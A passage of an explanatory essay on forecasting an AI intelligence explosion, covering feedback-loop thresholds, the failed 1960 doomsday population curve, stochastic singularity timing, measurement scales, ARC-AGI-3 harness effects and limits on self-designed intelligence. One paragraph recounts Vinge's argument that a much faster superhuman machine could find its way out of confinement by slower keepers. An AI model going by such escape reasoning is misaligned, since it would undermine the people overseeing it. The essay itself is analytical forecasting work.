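The product must exceed 1, so the second quantity must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

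To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the sixteen points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies did not clearly show that AI helped programmers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's technical staff were reporting in a survey that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over sixteen points is

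4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, the gain would have had to be more than ninefold. Even with Chan and colleagues' higher value of r, the threshold would fall only to about 11%.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it rests on people's impressions of their own work and faster staff don't speed up the experiments they wait for. On this evidence, today's loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' example, because full automation would make research effort rise in step with software quality. The second and third quantities would then multiply to 1, so whether the loop could sustain an acceleration would depend only on whether r is above 1.

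An average over sixteen points can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more to research now than it did in 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, though this figure, like the company's agent-days, measures activity rather than results.

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the cost of training would only halve, and progress would speed up briefly and then stall. The acceleration might also remain narrow, a possibility Reed raised.

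To do better than a rough calculation, forecasters would need to know how AI companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running the agents.

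## Whether early measurements can reveal the later course

If AI companies published everything about their research budgets that Cunningham and colleagues wanted to know, forecasters could measure how strong the loop is now. But they would still have to extrapolate to predict its later course, as von Foerster and his colleagues did for world population with a curve that worked well for thirty years and then failed completely.

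### The population that was due to become infinite

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article for the journal *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted the curve

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. This is nearly the same as dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity in late 2026. The day they chose, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday.

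They reasoned that fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at keeping its members alive, and its growth rate would rise with its size. If the growth rate is proportional to the population, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example of computers that speed up their own design.

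The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and the predicted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Napoleon to within 30, and they themselves to within about ten. Most of this improvement came from being closer to the date, since Charlemagne was more than 1,200 years from it and they were 66. As a share of the time left, the error fell only from about a quarter to about a seventh.

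Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population, and the subtitle of his own article made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. For a while, the population was ahead of his formula. Pielke's *Doomsday Friday* (2026) notes that the formula gives about 5.0 billion people for 1990, and the world had already passed 5 billion by 1987. But it gives 26.6 billion for 2020 and more than 200 billion for the predicted doomsday, which has now passed with about 8.3 billion people alive.

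Population didn't fall below the curve until the mid-1990s, long after its growth had stopped accelerating. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead of schedule in 1994. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), citing ABC News, puts the peak of population growth at about 2.3% a year, in 1963. The formula implied only about 1.6% for that year. Its implied rate then rose to 2.3% in 1984 and 2.9% in 1993, while the real rate fell. The surplus built up in the 1960s and 1970s hid this change by keeping population above the curve. Someone who only compared the number of people with the curve would have thought the model was accurate for three decades after growth stopped accelerating.

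Families were having fewer children as schooling spread and people moved to cities. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall thinks that the mathematics was sound but that von Foerster and his co-authors mistook the conditions of their time for permanent ones. He points out that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic population growth would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

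Von Foerster and his co-authors proposed halving the birth rate through a control mechanism they called the "peoplo-stat". Nobody ever built one, but the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

The margin of 5.5 years allowed for the scatter of the estimates around the curve, but not for the chance that the curve was the wrong one. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the fit, suggests that a curve with a slightly different exponent also fits reasonably well but reaches infinity around 2100.

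### Why no stretch of data settles it

Toby Ord of Oxford University gives a general reason for this kind of failure in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The standard growth equation assumes that the speed of progress is proportional to some power of A, the quality of AI. Ord allows it to be any function of A:

dA/dt = f(A).

A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

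t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

The model has a finite-time singularity if this total is finite, and otherwise not.

The growth rates f(A) = A^1.001 and f(A) = A log A lead to different outcomes when both start at A = 10. With A^1.001, A becomes infinite after about 998 units of time, so there is a singularity. With A log A, the time needed to reach a level A is log(log A) minus a constant. This time grows extremely slowly as A increases, but it has no upper limit, so there is no singularity.

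A quantity that grows at rate A^1.001 reaches infinity in finite time and one that grows at rate A log A does not, but anyone watching the two would guess the opposite. After nine units of time, the A log A quantity is a number with more than 8,000 digits, while the A^1.001 quantity has a value of only about 86,000. At equal levels of A, the A^1.001 quantity grows more slowly until A has almost 4,000 digits.

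The difficulty remains even when the measurements are exact. Changing f only above the highest level in a finite record can create or remove a singularity without altering any data point. To extend the record, a forecaster has to assume that f keeps the same form.

Ord thinks A log A could plausibly describe AI research. If A is the number of automated researchers, each might contribute in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from one another's work. He concedes that only a narrow range of functions produces growth that is faster than exponential but stops short of a singularity, and that research could easily fall outside that range. Ray Kurzweil preferred A log A because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

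Hardly anyone expects AI to reach infinity, and progress could become much faster even if it never does. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. But a milder version of the problem with the integral also affects finite forecasts. Measurements at today's level of AI do not determine how fast progress will be when AI is a hundred times better. They are a better guide to the next doubling, because the mechanism has less room to change.

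### A loop that takes at least a month

The delays that the growth equation leaves out add up to the generation time, which is the time one trip round the improvement loop takes. Suppose that it is exactly a month, and that each trip adds A² to A. Starting from 2, the monthly values are

2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 …

The continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after half a month, but the monthly version never does, because each trip around the loop adds a finite amount and a year contains only twelve trips. The same holds for any loop with a minimum generation time, however short that time is and however large the gains become.

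In the example, the doubling time, by contrast, falls from 0.63 months during the first trip to 0.36, then 0.18, then 0.09. A forecaster who tracked only doubling times would see them roughly halve at each step and might predict a singularity.

A singularity requires very little else if the generation time falls to zero fast enough. For example, if the generation time halves with each generation, infinitely many generations fit into two months. Ord shows that adding just 1 to A in each generation would then produce a singularity.

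Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a continuous equation in which improvements help research only after a fixed delay. In their model, any delay, however short, rules out a singularity, though growth is still explosive. With a delay of three months and r at 1.39, the number of doublings so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof does not cover a system that can also improve in some way without delay.

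AI research has many loops of very different lengths. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to current chip-printing technology takes decades, training a new model takes months, and rewriting the software that lets a model act as an agent takes seconds. He expects the very short loops to run out of gains quickly because they improve only a small part of the whole. He also doubts that anyone can shorten the longer ones to nearly zero.

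He therefore thinks an explosion might go through phases. Growth would speed up while automation shortened the loop. Once the loop could get no shorter, growth might continue at a high but steady percentage rate, and later level off. Data from the first phase could fit a runaway curve very well, as the population data did in 1960, and mislead anyone who extended the curve past the point where the loop stopped shrinking.

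### What chance does to the date

Even if a forecaster knew f exactly and there were no delay, the date would still be uncertain, because research progress depends partly on luck. In a preprint from October 2026, Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve of the growth equation with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies the quality of AI by the same factor and raises the average rate at which later ones arrive. However long the wait for the next improvement has lasted, the expected further wait is the same, as it is for the decay of a radioactive atom.

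As in the smooth model, this process blows up if and only if r is above 1, regardless of luck. But luck turns the single date into a spread of dates, whose width depends on the size of the individual improvements. The following figures use ε = 0.39, the value in Chan and colleagues' example, and the same initial pace of progress, equivalent to one doubling in 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Average months to the singularity | 5% to 95% range | Chance of less than a year |
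|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | practically none |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Many small improvements average out, so the date is nearly fixed, whereas a few large ones leave it less certain. Nobody knows which row is closest to AI research, and Li and colleagues admit that the size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in the data. Steady tuning of existing methods would suggest the upper rows, and occasional new ideas that everyone then adopts would suggest the lower ones.

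The forecast becomes more precise in absolute terms as the date approaches, but not in relative terms. If each improvement is a doubling, the 5% to 95% range for the time left runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. This is about 10 to 32 months when a doubling is expected to take 4.5 months, and 2.1 to 7.1 months when it is expected to take one month. The later end of the range remains more than three times as far away as the earlier end because the process after each improvement is a faster copy of the whole process.

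This matters to anyone who has to prepare. Suppose that a government needs twelve months to put some protection in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time. It has to begin while the expected doubling time is at least

12 / 2.148 ≈ 5.6 months.

Chan and colleagues' example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so a government that waited for the start would already be too late by this standard.

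Li and colleagues do not present this as a forecast of AI development. They assume that improvements arrive independently, that none makes things worse, and that ε stays constant. A different rule for the waiting times would give different ranges.

### If r is uncertain too

The table above treats r as known. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate whose 90% interval runs from 0.727 to 2.094, so it includes both a loop that fizzles and one that runs away very fast. In the smooth model, with β at 1.01, the wait in months is about

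6.5 / ε, where ε = 1.01 × (r − 1).

The singularity comes after six months if r is 2.09, 17 months if r is 1.39, more than five years if r is 1.1, and more than fifty years if r is 1.01.

Li and colleagues turned the interval into probabilities by assuming that the logarithm of r follows a bell curve matched to the interval's two ends. On that assumption, r has a 74% chance of exceeding 1. If it does, the median wait between full automation and blow-up is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten. Overall, the process has about a 63% chance of blowing up within five years of full automation, an 11% chance of doing so later and a 26% chance of never doing so.

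The average wait is infinite even among the cases where the singularity is certain to come, because values of r just above 1 give arbitrarily long waits. Such a model therefore has no finite expected date, and forecasters who use it should report a median or a range instead. Li and colleagues present the bell curve as an illustration. A different curve through the same two ends could put more or less weight near 1, where the long waits are.

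People might also change the course after the measurements, as families did with population. Li and colleagues consider a company that moves some of its automated researchers from making AI more capable to other work, such as safety. If it permanently moves half of them, the singularity still comes but takes about 2.6 times as long. If the share it moves grows as the AI improves, reaching 47% when the AI is ten times as good as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as good, growth becomes only exponential. No measurement at the start could reveal which policy the company will later follow.

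### When an observer could tell

Li and colleagues calculate how long forecasters would need to watch progress to detect acceleration, under conditions that favour the observer as much as possible. The observer sees every improvement from the beginning and knows when each one arrived. She also knows the initial rate and exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next if the process were accelerating. After a number of improvements fixed in advance, she has to say whether progress is accelerating or growing at a steady exponential rate, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

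| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Quality of AI by then, relative to the start | Average months elapsed, if accelerating | Months left (5% to 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 | 9.4–10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 | 4.4–6.9 |
| Doubling | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 | 0.85–2.8 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 | 0.08–0.64 |

The third column follows from the second, since nine doublings multiply the quality of AI by 2⁹ = 512. The observer can recognise acceleration only from the shrinking gaps between improvements, and the length of each gap depends partly on luck. When progress comes in small steps, she soon has many gaps to compare and can decide with most of the time still ahead. With doublings, she can be confident only once progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start and the singularity is probably less than three months away. The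 5% standard is somewhat arbitrary, but relaxing it a little doesn't help much, since her chance of error is still 6.4% after eight doublings.

A real observer would have a harder task. Li and colleagues expect that she would need about 1.6 times as many improvements if she didn't know the initial rate, though they have not proved it. If she didn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements would be enough, because the acceleration could always be too slight to detect. If she checked after every improvement, as a monitor presumably would, she would need a stricter standard to avoid false alarms.

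She would also have to decide what counts as one improvement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, grouped into 372 families of related results. It withdrew three of them after someone found a sign error. It is hard to say how many new ideas this amounts to, and improvements to AI itself are harder to count because companies keep many of them secret.

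The observer in the model has only a list of dates, but a real observer can also examine what drives the process. Li and colleagues make no claim about observers who have this additional information. Birth rates and growth rates, for example, revealed the end of accelerating population growth decades before the population count did.

### What better data would buy

Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Doubling times can't replace these figures. Suppose one company doubles the efficiency of its software in a three-month loop, and another quadruples it in a six-month loop. Both have a doubling time of three months. But if no loop can be shorter than three months, only the second company can still speed up by shortening its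 loop. The first would have to make larger gains in each loop. A series of reports could also show generation times levelling off, which would be a reason to expect less acceleration even before the models' performance showed a slowdown.

Independent measures of automation would help to show whether the growth equation applies yet. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI's count of agent-days does not measure effective research labour or estimate r. Estimating the returns to automated labour would require knowing how much more a team discovers when it gets more agents but no more computing power for experiments. An evaluator with access to a company's records could look for such cases, or ask the company to create some.

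Repeated estimates of the returns would be more informative than a single one. Ord would look at the elasticity of f, the percentage by which progress speeds up when A rises by 1%. A value above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 is some evidence against it, but he thinks forecasters should also ask how the value has been changing. If it fell from 1.4 to 1.3 to 1.2 over three successive years, the average would be evidence of runaway growth, but the trend would be a sign that the elasticity might soon drop below 1. Forecasting becomes very hard when the elasticity is close to 1, because measurements of AI are too rough to distinguish 1.02 from 0.98, and the two lead to entirely different futures.

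If better data narrowed r to between 1.2 and 1.6, the smooth model would put the wait after full automation at about 11 to 32 months, compared with anything from six months to never under the present interval for r. But if improvements come in doublings, luck alone produces a range about as wide as 11 to 32 months, even with a perfect measurement of r. That range would narrow only if progress turned out to come in smaller steps.

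## How intelligent the result might be

A forecaster who knew the exact date of the singularity would still not know what kinds of minds would exist by then. In the standard growth equation, a rising A means more automated researchers on the same chips. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, because the researchers need not become any more intelligent. He treats the equation as a rough lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. He thinks the lack of a model for this remains an important gap.

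### A faster mind or a different one

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity (a human-like mind run faster) from strong superhumanity (a different kind of mind) while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. If masters who thought a million times more slowly than you locked you in your home, a year of your life would take up about half a minute of theirs, so you could surely find a way out. A machine with this advantage would be only weakly superhuman, and Vinge guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks would be more than 57,000 years for the machine.

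Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like. He thought many speculations about superintelligence describe only the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would give the best guesses about the world after the singularity.

Speed can still matter, despite Vinge's example of the speeded-up dog. A dog can't design a better brain, however long it lives, but a human-like researcher with a thousand years to work might. Weak superhumanity could therefore lead to strong superhumanity, if such researchers discovered how to build a different kind of mind.

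### What a speed explosion would look like

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) argued that computing speed could grow without limit without anyone noticing an explosion of intelligence. He imagined a virtual world of simulated people. If the computers speed up the people and their surroundings equally, the people notice nothing unless they can see the outside world, which seems to slow down. If each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example, they could live through an endless future in a few years of outside time without any of them becoming more intelligent.

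People outside a virtual society would soon lose track of events inside it. For a while they could watch recordings in slow motion, falling further behind. Later they could monitor only crude statistics. Hutter adds that data compressed as far as possible look like random noise, so a very advanced virtual society might look like noise too.

If a mind speeds up and its surroundings do not, it can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it also waits longer for new information. For a researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, a week-long experiment lasts the equivalent of 19 years. Hutter thinks there may be a limit to how much any mind can do with limited information.

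Extra computing power could also go into running more minds. Each would be no more intelligent, although the group might be, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve with the number of individuals who make them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips might run 20 million automated researchers, which would be an enormous workforce but not necessarily more intelligent as a group than one of them alone.

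### A highest possible score

Shane Legg and Hutter had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed it as a number, which has roughly this form:

Υ = Σ w(e) × V(e).

The sum covers every environment e that an agent might face. V(e) is the agent's expected performance in e, and the weight w(e) is larger for simpler environments. The total lies between 0 and 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can carry out its calculations. Real machines could keep getting closer to that score without reaching it.

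So intelligence can't grow without limit on this scale. Hutter uses chess to show how much this depends on the choice of scale. Suppose that perfect play counts as an intelligence of I = 1, and that programs improve steadily until they reach it. If we measure intelligence as

1 / (1 − I)

instead, then 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, 0.999 becomes 1,000 and perfect play becomes infinite. The new scale has a finite-time singularity, although the programs are the same. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a gain of 0.001 makes a program only a tiny bit more intelligent. He allows, however, that a tiny advantage among nearly perfect agents might decide which of them survives, much as a split second can decide a race.

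Hutter doesn't know where people stand on the scale. If they are far below the top, machines could become incomprehensibly more intelligent than people despite the limit. If people are close to the top, even machines with enormous computing power would be only somewhat more intelligent. He doubts that people are that close but can't rule it out.

He thinks the origin would have little influence on the final level of intelligence. He expects agents that compete for computing power to grow more intelligent until they resemble AIXI as closely as their computers allow, whether the first ones were copies of human minds or wholly artificial. This assumes that nothing stops the process.

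### The same progress on different scales

In practice, researchers measure AI with tests, and the choice of scale is a problem there too. Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them. A chess program that gains 100 Elo points a year improves linearly on that scale. But every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so the program's odds grow exponentially, by about 78% a year. It is unclear whether linear or exponential growth is the better description of its progress.

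The choice of scale makes less difference to whether progress has a finite-time singularity. If a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But the choice can matter when one scale has a maximum and the other has none. Suppose a system's success rate on some kind of task rises by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Success rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
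|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 20 |
| 1 | 96% | 25 |
| 2 | 97% | 33 |
| 3 | 98% | 50 |
| 4 | 99% | 100 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The right-hand column reaches infinity in five months, but this means only that the system no longer makes mistakes on these tasks. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a singularity that comes from how people measure something. Quantities at the edge of a black hole once seemed to become infinite, until physicists found that a change of coordinates removed the problem.

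METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, behaves in a similar way. It is the length of task, by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. An infinite time horizon would mean that a model could do such tasks perfectly at any length. The model might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. (METR's present tasks go up to only 16 hours, so it couldn't measure such a horizon anyway.)

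### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the games but every leading AI model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score for each level is

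(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 100 scores 1%. At 50 actions it scores 4%, at 20 it scores 25%, and at 10 it scores 100%. Steady gains in efficiency therefore look like a sudden leap, and the score then stops rising even if the model goes on improving.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day in September 2026. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the benchmark's games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

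| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the 1 / (1 − I) scale, its two best results would be about 2.7 and 1,000.

Both results are legitimate. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to all users, but not harnesses built for the test. But comparing results across harnesses is misleading. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, where Astra scored about eight times as high. Many reports compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% from a different harness, which makes the gain almost thirteenfold. TNW's *OpenAI’s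 AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison. Yet OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described in July how much Sol gained from the same two features.

On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This is an easier standard than the second-best of ten first-time players, which the official score used at the launch in March. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

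Success on one set of puzzles may not carry over fully to another. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 almost quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. When one of those games combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

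Astra's two scores came from the same model, so even complete knowledge of its training would not have been enough to predict its score. A forecaster would also have needed to know what kind of memory the model would have during the test.

### Where the growth might stop

Ord warns that an intelligence explosion might stop well before the limits of intelligence, though people sometimes assume it wouldn't and picture the resulting systems as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Some of the limits he lists would apply however the explosion began. Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments to learn about the world. Resources are also limited, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and expansion beyond it would be slow.

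Developers' choices of method might limit intelligence more tightly than physics does. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use computing power much less efficiently than some unknown alternative. Training data also lack much of what people know but never put into words. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and Ord thinks performance may level off where no such check exists. If so, knowing the training method would help predict the kind of intelligence that results, which might be outstanding at mathematics but much less impressive in fields where work is hard to grade. But a sufficiently inventive system might replace the method its developers chose.

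The process could also stall because of some limitation in the starting AI. This is the clearest way in which an origin could fix an endpoint, though having a less capable system at the start isn't enough. In the simplest equation with a ceiling K,

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

a system that begins at A = 1 and one that begins at A = 10 both approach K. The one that begins at 10 just gets there sooner.

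A system's starting level of intelligence would matter if there were a gap in the improvements that systems could find. Suppose they can find improvements at every level below 100 and from 150 upwards, but none in between. A system that starts at 10 then stalls at 100, while one that starts at 150 continues until it meets a higher limit. The gap would be a lasting limit only if human researchers couldn't help the stalled system get past it with a new idea. Nobody knows whether such gaps exist or where they are, so this kind of endpoint is very hard to predict, even for someone who knows the starting system well.

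### A theorem about designers and their designs

One argument from mathematical logic, if it applied to real machines, would mean that a machine could be no more intelligent than its designer. Samuel Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, studied imaginary agents that never act or observe anything. They have unlimited time to list facts, know every logical consequence of what they know, and are never wrong. A computer program could in principle produce each agent's complete list.

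Alexander ranks these agents by ordinals, which start with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, then continue into the infinite with ω, ω + 1 and, much later, ω × 2 and ω². A program can stand for an ordinal, and one that prints nothing stands for 0. If everything a program prints is a program that stands for an ordinal, the first program stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all of those. So a program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and one that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on for ever stands for ω. Finding programs for larger and larger ordinals takes creativity and skill at spotting patterns. Alexander measures an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal larger than all those for which it recognises a program.

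Alexander proves that if agent A knows agent B's code and knows that B is truthful, then A is more intelligent than B. The proof assumes that A knows the rule about printing programs.

1. A knows a program that prints every program B recognises as standing for an ordinal.
2. A knows that B is never wrong, so all the printed programs really do stand for ordinals.
3. The program that prints them therefore stands for an ordinal too, and a larger one than any that B recognises.
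4. A can work this out, so A ranks above B.

A machine that designed another would presumably know its code and want it to believe nothing false. Alexander infers that, under these assumptions, no machine could design one more intelligent than itself. He also has a result that applies even if one rejects his measure. There can be no endless chain of agents in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next, because their ranks would have to fall at every step and ordinals can't keep falling for ever. He presents these results as a reason for scepticism about an intelligence explosion, not as a disproof.

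He also points out an exception in which two machines each write part of a third and keep their part secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the theorem would not rule out the third machine being more intelligent than both.

The argument doesn't cover trained systems, for a different reason. A developer may have a model's complete code and parameters, and may want it to be truthful, but doesn't know that it believes only truths. Today's language models plainly make mistakes. The result about endless chains also doesn't rule out a chain of ten thousand generations, and an intelligence explosion doesn't require an infinite one.

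The measure is a poor guide to what machines can do, because it doesn't count speed or the ability to act in the world. It also has the odd consequence that one of Alexander's ideal agents would immediately rank above a truthful superintelligence if it obtained the superintelligence's code and knew that the superintelligence was truthful. A person who obtained the same code would probably not immediately become better at chemistry or chess.
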